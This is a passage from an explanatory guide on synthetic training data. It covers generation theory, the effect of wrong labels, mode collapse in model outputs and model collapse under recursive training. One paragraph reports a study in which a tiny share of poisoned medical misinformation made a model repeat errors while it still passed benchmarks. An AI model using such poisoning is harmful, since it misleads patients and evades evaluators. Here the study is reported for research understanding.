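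For example, suppose language 1 contains the powers of 2, language 2 contains all numbers with no prime factors other than 2 and 3, language 3 also allows the factor 5, and so on through the primes. Another language contains every positive whole number. A generator that has seen 2, 8 and 12 can rule out language 1, but the target language could still be any of the others. The generator will lack breadth if it assumes language 2 and the target is larger, or hallucinate if it assumes that all numbers are valid and the target is smaller. More examples don't remove this uncertainty, because any finite set of numbers has a largest prime factor and therefore fits both the language of all numbers and one of the smaller languages.

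Negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid, remove the difficulty. If the generator learns that 5 is invalid, it can rule out every language that contains 5, including the language of all numbers. As it sees more labelled strings, it can choose the first language on its list that fits all the labels. Any wrong language listed before the correct one will eventually conflict with a label. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that negative examples make consistency and breadth compatible for any list of languages. In a synthetic data pipeline, examples that a verifier rejects can serve as negative examples.

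The impossibility result also depends on a very demanding definition of breadth. Kleinberg and Wei proposed a weaker one that ranks strings, with simpler or more plausible ones first. The generator produces one string at a time, and its score is the share of the language it covers as the count extends further and further down the ranking. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) explains that, by this measure, a generator can eventually stop making errors and still cover half of the language. Half is the maximum because the generator gets no credit for strings already given as examples, and an opponent who chooses the examples can use up the other half.

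Ganju and colleagues then added deadlines, so that the string in position i counts only if the generator produces it by step D(i). For some lists of languages, any generator that eventually stops making errors can end up covering almost none of the target in time. But a generator whose error rate only shrinks towards zero can still cover half of it in time, as long as the deadlines grow faster than i.

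In the example with numbers, a cautious generator that has seen only powers of 2 will keep to powers of 2 and miss the deadlines for 3, 5 and 7. A generator that occasionally outputs such numbers will make some errors if the target is language 1, but will cover more of the target if it is a larger language. The necessary error rate can be very low. If D(i) = i², the rate after t steps only has to fall more slowly than 1/√t, which is 0.1% when t is a million.

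These theorems concern endless streams of examples and the worst-case target, so they don't predict the error rate or coverage of any real model. A generator with 1% errors could cover nearly every kind of request that a support desk receives without contradicting the theorems. Ganju and colleagues remark that the strict definitions of breadth make a collapse in variety look inevitable, which fits poorly with how current models behave. But the example with numbers does illustrate a practical difficulty. A generator may not be able to learn from valid examples alone where the valid cases end, and the developer may have to supply that information another way.

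### What wrong examples do to the student

The harm from wrong examples depends heavily on whether they repeat the same error. Suppose 100 generated examples state a company's refund period, and 40 of them give the correct 30 days. If the other 60 each give a different wrong answer, the correct one is still by far the most common, and the student will learn to prefer it. If all 60 give 14 days, the student will learn 14 days, even though the error rate is 60% in both cases.

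The same is true of numerical labels. If each label misses the true value by about 10 units in a random direction, the average of 100 labels misses it by about 1, because random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. But if every label is 3 units too high, the average is also 3 units too high, no matter how many examples the developer adds.

An older experiment on images of handwritten digits shows how much random error a student model can tolerate. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The trained network still recognised more than 90% of new digits. With ten possible digits, 100 random labels include each digit about 10 times, so adding the one correct label brings the right digit to about 11 and leaves each wrong digit at about 10.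 With enough examples, a network can learn from even this small difference.

Wrong answers can also do little harm when the aim is to teach reasoning. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 17,000 worked solutions from a stronger model. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose by 40 percentage points to 56.7%. When they trained it on solutions with wrong final answers instead, its accuracy was only 3.2% lower than with correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps did much more damage. Wrong answers probably did little harm because the model had already learned most of the mathematics and was learning how to work through a long problem, which a solution can demonstrate even if it ends in a mistake.

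Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *OpenThoughts*, which reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on building reasoning data. They tried many ways of verifying and filtering the generated answers, and none improved the student significantly. Filtering can make the data more accurate, but it also removes examples, often the hardest ones, that the student might have learned from. Both results come from students that learned by imitating solutions. Errors may be more harmful in reinforcement learning, where a wrong reference answer would cause wrong attempts to be rewarded.

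Consistent factual errors are much more dangerous. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to repeat medical errors, yet it scored as well as a clean model on common medical benchmarks. Because the misinformation was deliberate, the experiment doesn't measure how much harm a generator's ordinary mistakes would do.

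Generators are most likely to get rare facts wrong, and each rare fact may appear only once in a dataset, with no correct copies to offset a mistake. Asking the generator the same question several times can expose some of these errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such disagreement suggests guessing, but a generator that has learned a false date from its own training text may repeat it every time.

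## Why do generated examples crowd around typical answers?

Even a generator that makes no mistakes can produce an unrepresentative dataset, because language models tend to give a few typical answers where many would be equally valid. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most common value. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) reports an early case in which 909 of the 1,008 jokes that ChatGPT wrote were identical to one of 25 jokes.

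Current models still crowd around typical answers. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and ran each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and carrot 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Some categories were much more varied, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%.

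The one-word limit doesn't explain the result, since oak also came first in 95% of the replies when Parikh removed the limit. The models also don't simply choose the most common words in English. Only 14 categories had a most popular answer that was also the most common English word among the answers given. If models had chosen among those answers in proportion to word frequency, the most popular one would have made up 12% of replies on average instead of 63%. But this doesn't rule out pretraining as a cause, because a word's overall frequency is different from how often it appears as an example of a tree.

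People also favour typical answers, though less strongly. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with an older study that recorded the first example each participant thought of. The models' answers were more concentrated than the people's in 18 of the categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. Only 31% of people named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. The comparison is rough, because the participants were American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

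### Are newer models more alike?

Parikh also scored how unusual each model's answers are. The score of an answer a, called its surprisal, is

s(a) = −log₂ [(c(a) + 1) / (N + V)],

where c(a) is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of distinct answers. The added terms keep the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. An answer that makes up half of the others' answers scores about 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores about 2 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

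Four of the six main model families became more conformist over successive releases. OpenAI's GPT models fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's Gemini fell from 2.11 to 1.13 and then rose slightly. xAI's Grok fell from 1.82 to 1.17 and then levelled off, and Alibaba's Qwen fell from 1.98 to between 1.20 and 1.57. DeepSeek's models moved up and down.

Scores for Anthropic's Claude models also fell at first, from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest of all 105 models. Among later releases, Opus 5 (1.67), Fable 5 (1.76) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98) moved back towards less common answers, but Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 all scored between 1.19 and 1.35.

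Across the six families, scores show no clear trend from older to newer models. The correlation between release order and score is −0.27, but it shrinks to −0.12 and is no longer statistically significant when models are compared only with others of similar size. Scores also varied with settings, averaging 1.54 by default and 2.10 without reasoning among the 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off. A developer who wants varied examples may therefore have to give up some of the reasoning that helps make them correct.

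### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied longer answers. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 responses to each from every model, focusing on 25 models. They measured the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. When models were asked for metaphors about time, their responses appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

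Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8.

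So two responses can pass the threshold without sharing an idea. But the original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so a real effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Among 750 new responses, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. In responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The answers are highly concentrated, but around one idea rather than two, with some rare alternatives. Many of these alternatives come from a few models that offered a list of metaphors instead of one.

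Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers than models. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might choose it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The One-Word Census counts exact matches, which avoids the problem with embeddings. It also includes a human comparison, but only for single words.

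### Raters' tastes and the mathematics of reward

One proposed cause is bias in the human judgements used in preference tuning. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to prefer the response to which a base model (one that has only been pretrained) assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. Tuning a model on these preferences therefore trains it to produce typical responses.

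The usual training method can turn a slight preference into a near-total one. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, the developer rewards the model for responses that raters would like and penalises it for moving too far from its starting point. The model maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(y) is the reward for response y, π is the new model's distribution over responses, and π₀ is the starting model's. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this expression is

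π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. If β is 0.1, the trained model should give the first about 2.7 times as often as the second, and if β is 0.01, about 22,000 times as often. When two responses have equal rewards, training preserves any imbalance between them in the starting model. As Parikh notes, GX-Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that common settings of this method specify a target with a single mode. On this account, successful training produces mode collapse, so better optimisation won't prevent it.

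Typicality bias makes this worse. Suppose three responses are equally good, and the starting model gives them 70%, 25% and 5% of the time. If raters' liking for familiar text adds α log π₀(y) to the reward, the formula becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β).

When α equals β, this squares the original probabilities, and the shares become about 88%, 11% and 0.5%. The rarest response loses nine-tenths of its share, although nobody thought it was worse than the others.

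A reward model usually replaces human raters, and it may score responses differently even when people see no difference between them. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared them with scores from reward models and language-model judges. The scores matched human ratings less closely when people considered the responses similar in quality. In such cases, a small, arbitrary difference in reward could eliminate a good alternative.

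### Fine-tuning exposes an older concentration

Preference tuning can't be the whole explanation, because most of the narrowing seems to happen before it. Parikh tested a version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters after each stage of training:

| Training completed | Surprisal | Share matching the most popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.88 bits | 23% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 bits | 54% |
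| Preference tuning | 2.18 bits | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.15 bits | 57% |

The first step partly reflects learning to answer the question at all, since a base model only continues the text it receives. To separate the two effects, Parikh examined the probabilities that the model assigned to the most popular answers. The base model already ranked the most popular answer first in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning didn't increase that share, but it did raise the probability that the model assigned to the most popular answer.

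Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether fine-tuning creates preferences or reveals them. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors covered the five test topics or used the comparisons they expected to see. They then had the model write 100 metaphors on each topic. It clearly favoured one comparison for four of the five topics, including a river for time, although the fine-tuning data had taught it only the format.

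Next, the researchers added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data. When it was already the model's most common metaphor for that topic, its share of responses rose to between 48% and 92%. When it was the model's sixth most common, its share reached only 1–12%. Food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, had no visible effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its responses. The food metaphor for time took hold only after the researchers included five to seven copies.

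The researchers also produced the concentration without fine-tuning. Base models gave varied metaphors when they continued the phrase "Here is a metaphor about time", but when "Sure! Happy to help." came first, 87% of Llama's metaphors used a river and 85% of Olmo's used a thief. Assistant-style text seems to be enough to narrow the range of answers. The special markers that separate turns in a chat may have a similar effect. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers narrow the range of responses, even with settings that make a model's choices more random.

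Fine-tuning may be able to introduce a preference as well as amplify one. Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify one, but their own result with repeated copies suggests that this is too strong, and they tested fine-tuning on only one small model with a small dataset. The word "serendipity" may be a counterexample. The Olmo base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common choice, at 14%. Parikh found that the fine-tuning data included a simulated tool for picking random words, which returned "serendipity" most often. This is only a correlation, but it shows how one generator's most common choice could pass to another model through synthetic data.

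Training choices can also widen the range. Two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained base scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits in the census, so the difference must come from their later training.

### Asking for variety

The simplest remedy is to make the model's choices more random, usually by raising the temperature, which makes the probabilities of possible next tokens more even. This often makes the text less coherent, so Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which excludes tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. Even then, 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, so its failure doesn't mean that other methods will fail. Some services also ignore the temperature setting. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, which should remove nearly all randomness, the outputs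 of 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before.

Developers can also ask for originality. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, using 15 models and 12 topics. One asked for a creative metaphor, and another told the model to write as a poet known for startling images. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a language model could classify. The poet prompt nearly tripled a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, so much of the apparent gain may have come from more varied wording.

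A request for something unusual can produce a new typical answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the ordinary request, but durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%.

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means asking a model for several answers at once. VentureBeat gives the wording as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the procedure with jokes about coffee. The model lists five jokes and gives each a probability, such as 0.35 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did.

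Asking for a list of answers may increase variety more than asking for their probabilities. A model that answers the same request five separate times can give the same answer every time, but a list of five normally contains five different items. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared a plain request for many answers with the same request plus probabilities. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, adding probabilities raised the coverage of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 92.4% to 93.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%. The original verbalized sampling prompt had lower coverage than the plain request for both models, at 89.3% for Llama and 77.6% for GPT-4o.

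### Choosing the variety outside the model

A more reliable approach is to make some of the choices outside the model. The company with the support desk could list its products, the faults each one can have and the types of customer who write in. A program would then draw one entry from each list, and the generator would write a request to match. If the program draws a smoking battery one time in 20, about 5% of the generator's instructions will specify one, however rarely the model would have produced one without being told to.

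The largest test of variety under such instructions, *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics from the Poetry Foundation to get 3,720 kinds of poem. Language models turned these into 70,680 prompts, and 16 models responded with about 1.1 million poems. The poems covered every form and topic on the lists but were repetitive in what the lists didn't control. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Similarly, a support desk's generator might write about every fault on its list but make every customer polite and articulate.

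Developers can also put random material in the prompt, such as a few words from a dictionary or a real example. Fortier and colleagues found that replacing the sample metaphors in a prompt with ones about nature shifted a base model's answers towards things like mist, seeds and fog. The seed problems in the school mathematics experiment by Wang and colleagues served the same purpose. A program should make the random choice, because a typical model asked to pick a random word might choose "serendipity" nearly half the time.

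Base models are another source of variety, since fine-tuning hasn't narrowed their answers as much. But they often fail to follow instructions, and the experiment with "Sure! Happy to help." shows that an unsuitable prompt can make their answers as narrow as an assistant's.

Using several generators dilutes habits that only one of them has. Google's Gemma 3 models used the word "plea" in 26–53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. If a developer mixed the most extreme Gemma model equally with models from four other families, "plea" would appear in at most about 12% of the poems. But "light" would still appear in more than 40%, because all the models overuse it. Even the models' second choices overlap. In the census, when models didn't name ketchup as a condiment, 91% of their answers were mustard.

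Adding a model that gives more unusual answers can bring in errors as well as variety. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest surprisal in the census, and 32% of its answers were unique to it. Parikh checked 22 of these unique answers and found that 15 were valid. Most of the other seven didn't fit the category, such as "barometer" as a type of weather.

Developers who train their own generators can try to preserve variety from the start. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods, including Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many valid outputs for each request, and DivPO, which keeps rare, high-quality responses when selecting preference data. Variety matters beyond a single dataset because developers may train later models on a narrow generator's output.

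### Is the missing variety still in the model?

Matthews and Hamilton argue that models can write varied poems but seldom do, which they describe as laziness. Each of the 16 models rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, counting only rhymes within two lines of each other. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31–50% of all uses. In a collection of human poems, the figure was about 12%, although that collection has only 1,442 poems and a different mix of forms. Some of the variety in the models' rhymes probably came from the prompts, which covered 248 topics, so the result doesn't show that the models would produce it without varied prompts.

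If a generator can produce varied examples, a developer could generate far more than needed and discard most of the common ones. This works for uncommon cases but takes far more attempts for rare ones. By the same formula as for real samples, a developer needs about 3 million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a case that the generator produces once in a million. Rare outputs are also more likely to need checking. For example, the unusual words in the poems included the nonstandard "unrelentless", which Qwen models used in 20 poems.

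### Variety is not the same as the right proportions

A developer could remove the concentration completely and still have an unrepresentative dataset. Suppose the developer makes the support desk's generator write equal numbers of routine, unusual and critical requests. The new set includes all three kinds, but it is further from the real proportions than the original set, which had no critical requests (a total variation distance of 0.37, compared with 0.25).

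Models' answers are sometimes too varied to begin with. In the older study of people's first answers, 66% of the American participants named the United States when asked for a country. The models in the census named it twice in 820 answers and spread their other choices over Japan, France, Canada and others. A prompt that increased variety would make the models a worse match for those participants. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models can be too narrow or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning on examples from the target can correct both problems. Matching the target's variety is especially important for simulated survey answers.

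Most of the remedies above can't determine the right proportions. The probabilities in verbalized sampling are the model's own estimates. An outside list is only as representative as the frequencies the developer assigns to its entries, and those frequencies have to come from real data.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) describes a system that uses real conversations between mathematics tutors and students to guide the generation of new ones. The system first plans a conversation as a sequence of moves, such as the student expressing confusion or the tutor giving a hint. A language model then writes the words. The planner is a generative flow network, which learns to produce each plan with a probability proportional to its score, and plans that resemble real conversations score higher. If there were only two possible plans, with scores of 3 and 1, it should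 produce the first 75% of the time and the second 25%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty would push towards producing the first every time.

With GPT-5.6 Terra writing the words, this method reached a coverage score of 0.57, compared with 0.17 for the same planner trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 Terra on its own reached 0.09, even though its prompts included example conversations and scenarios drawn from real ones. Held-out real conversations scored 0.96. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the generated conversations to predict whether a real student's confusion would be resolved. These classifiers scored 0.65 with the new method and 0.50 with the language model alone, compared with 0.79 when trained on real conversations.

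The researchers didn't check whether the generated conversations followed the plans, and a classifier could still easily tell generated conversations from real ones. The method also needed 2,500 real tutoring conversations, with every move labelled, to learn the proportions.

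## What happens when a model is trained on its own output?

Errors and gaps in a generated dataset can grow if the student later produces the training data for its successor. Researchers call the resulting decline over several generations model collapse. It can happen even if the generator makes no mistakes and doesn't favour typical answers, because every finite sample leaves out some rare cases.

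### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one support request in 1,000 concerns a charger that gives electric shocks. A developer collects 1,000 real requests and trains a model on them. The chance that none of them mentions the charger is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If the model reproduces the frequencies of its training data exactly, it will then give such requests a probability of zero and never write one, so no later model in the chain can learn about them. Even if the first sample includes the charger, a later one may not. When each model trains only on 1,000 examples from the model before, the probability that the charger has disappeared is 53% after two samples and 84% after ten.

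Averaging over many such chains hides the loss. The charger's expected frequency stays at one in 1,000 throughout, because it becomes about six times as common in the 16% of chains where it survives.

With 10,000 examples per generation, the chance of losing the charger within ten generations falls to about 18%, and with 100,000 it is practically zero. But even with 100,000 examples, cases that occur once in 100,000 are as likely to be lost as the charger was at first.

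Over a realistic number of generations, random sampling mainly threatens rare cases, because common ones last much longer. If the process continued forever, a single kind of request would take over the dataset, and each kind's chance of doing so would equal its original share. The support desk would have a 70% chance of ending up with only routine requests and a 5% chance of ending up with only critical ones. But with 10,000 examples per generation, it would take about 7,000 generations to halve the chance that two randomly chosen examples are of different kinds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) derives limits on the speed of this process for several simple distributions.

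A preference for typical answers shrinks the share of rare requests much faster. Suppose the company sets its generator's temperature slightly low, at 0.9, and this raises the probability of each kind of request to the power 1/0.9 in every generation. (This is a simplification, because temperature acts on single tokens.) After ten generations, routine requests have grown from 70% to 95% of the total, while unusual requests have fallen from 25% to 5% and critical requests from 5% to 0.05%, even with unlimited samples.

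### The *Nature* experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the tail of the distribution, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Besides limited samples, they attribute collapse to models that are too simple for the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and to imperfect training procedures.

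Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This gave them a synthetic dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They then measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

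Without any of the original data, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations, a clear decline in performance. But the model's perplexity before any fine-tuning was 115, so the later generations retained much of the improvement the first one gained from training on real articles. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance declined only slightly.

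Some of the output was much worse than these averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations wrote more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. So the models became both less representative and less accurate.

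The experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from random sampling, because the models wrote their text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods over-represent typical text even if the model is perfect.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

In the version of the experiment without original data, each synthetic dataset replaced the one before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this is unrealistic, because new text on the internet adds to old text instead of replacing it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size.

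When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models' loss on test stories rose from one generation to the next. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger dataset wasn't the whole reason, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers discarded the original stories but generated enough new ones to make the dataset equally large.

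GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the stories in TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was also synthetic. This data seems to have protected the later models because it stayed the same, and its source seems not to have mattered.

Accumulating data worked less well for images of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The generated faces kept major differences, such as gender, but seemed to lose details such as glasses. Accumulation can therefore prevent a general collapse without fully protecting less common features.

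Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each generation adds T examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². The first model, which trains only on real data, has an expected error of

c = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

If each generation's labels replace the previous ones, the error of the nth model is c × n. If they accumulate, it is

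c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c. The terms shrink so quickly because the labels from generation i make up only one part in i of the data when they arrive, and the error measure squares their effect.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

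The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. Part of this pattern was known before the debate about language models. In 2020 the statisticians Awan and Cai warned that an estimate from a fitted model's output has twice the variance of one from the real data, as *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) notes.

Even with accumulation, the error ends up 64% higher than if the developer had trained on the real data alone. So this theorem shows that the harm has a limit, but it doesn't show that the synthetic data is useful. Accumulation also can't supply what the original data lacked. If none of the first 1,000 support requests mentioned the charger, keeping them in the training set won't teach the model about it.

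### Can a small share of synthetic data do harm?

According to *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), mixing in real data is not a general solution. The paper proves, in simplified settings, that collapse persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Giving the real examples more weight helps only if the weights remove almost all the synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that a synthetic share of 0.1% can be enough to cause collapse, while Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues put the figure at 1%.

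This is compatible with the limit that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved, because they use "collapse" to mean an error that grows without bound over the generations. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the word means that a model stops improving as its dataset grows.

A small share can have this effect because more data reduces random error but not consistent error, as with wrong labels. Suppose a developer estimates an average from data in which 1% of the examples are synthetic and, on average, 10 units too high. The synthetic examples will raise the estimate by 0.1 units on average, however much data the developer collects. If the random error is about 1 unit with 100 examples, this hardly matters. With a million examples, the random error is only 0.01 units, a tenth of the error from the synthetic examples, so collecting more of the same mixture would barely improve the estimate.

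The damage depends on the size of the dataset and on how much the synthetic examples differ from the real ones, so neither 0.1% nor 1% synthetic data is a safe limit in general. According to *Strong Model Collapse*, synthetic data that differs significantly from the real data generally harms larger models more, though this can reverse once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly. The theory treats synthetic data as a flawed copy of real data, so it is of little use for judging examples that a proof checker has accepted, which may be more accurate than the human text around them.

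Other work also finds that the amount of synthetic data matters. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) shows that a simple statistical model of language always collapses when trained only on synthetic data, and that a developer who mixes in real data must still limit the synthetic share. In pretraining experiments, *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* finds that models do worse as that share rises. But *Collapse or Thrive* tests several ways of combining real and synthetic data, on two statistical tasks and on fine-tuning a language model, and confirms that developers can contain collapse.

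### One real example in each round

In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied how little real data is enough for exponential families, a large group of simple statistical models. *Physical Review Letters* has since published their work, according to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026).

If such a model trains only on its own output, using the standard fitting method, it collapses for the same reason as in the charger example. Its expected averages stay the same from round to round, but random drift eventually carries it to an extreme it can't leave. Jangjoo and colleagues found that adding a single outside example in each round can prevent this, no matter how many examples the model generates.

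One real example in each round keeps its influence even when the number of examples the model generates per round, M, is enormous. This is surprising because one example among a million normally makes no difference. In each round, the model drifts randomly by about 1/√M, and the real example pulls it back by about 1/M. Over M rounds, the random steps partly cancel out and add up to about 1. The pulls all point towards the real data, so they also add up to about 1, which is comparable to the drift.

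According to the paper, the effect of a single outside data point depends on the model and on the data, although King's College London announced that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". The researchers also found that a prior, which pulls the model towards values chosen in advance, can prevent collapse in some models but not in others.

Avoiding total collapse is also much easier than keeping the right proportions. One of the paper's examples is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur. Suppose a Poisson model estimates how many smoking batteries customers report per day, and is given one day of real data in each round. If the true average is 5, the paper's formula implies that the estimate will vary around 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the true average is 0.05, or one report every 20 days, half of the time the estimate will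 be below 0.0003, or less than one report in nine years. Keeping the standard deviation to a tenth of this lower average would require about 1,000 days of real data in every round.

Nobody knows yet whether the result applies to language models. Researchers at King's College London report evidence of a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and hope to test larger models.

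### Ignoring what the model already predicts

A second remedy changes how the student learns. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that proposes a new training loss, truncated cross-entropy. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues had introduced this loss in *ForTIFAI*. This version replaces the usual loss for a token, −log p, with

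−log p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token and γ is a threshold such as 0.9. A model tends to be more confident about text that it wrote itself than about unfamiliar text. By ignoring the tokens it finds most predictable, training reduces the influence of synthetic text without anyone having to identify which text is synthetic.

The researchers tested this on Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters. In each of six stages, the current model rewrote all the earlier data, and the researchers added a fresh portion of real text. The share of real text fell from 100% to about 15%. They counted a model as failed when it scored below 75% on questions about the first portion, which the models had rewritten most often. With the usual loss, Llama failed between the first and second rewriting. With the truncated loss, it lasted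 about three rewritings, or 2.3 times as long, although the paper's conclusion gives a factor of 1.7.

Their other results are less impressive. After training on Wikipedia text, Llama's average score on tests of grammar, common sense and factual recall fell from 65.9% to 59.4% with the usual loss, and from 67.8% to 61.1% with the truncated one. The truncated loss gave a higher score before any synthetic data was used, but the score then fell by about the same amount.

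The threshold also needs careful tuning. In a simulation using a bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the loss of variety, but 0.80 could make the spread grow without limit. The method works against narrowing in general but uses no information about how broad the real distribution is.

Developers can also check or correct synthetic data before training on it. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) lists this among the remedies that can prevent collapse, but also cites a 2026 result by Qiao and colleagues that biased selection of examples can speed up collapse.

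### Why a closed loop can't learn more about its task

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) uses the data processing inequality to explain why some training loops improve a model and others degrade it. According to this theorem, processing data can't add information about the data's source.

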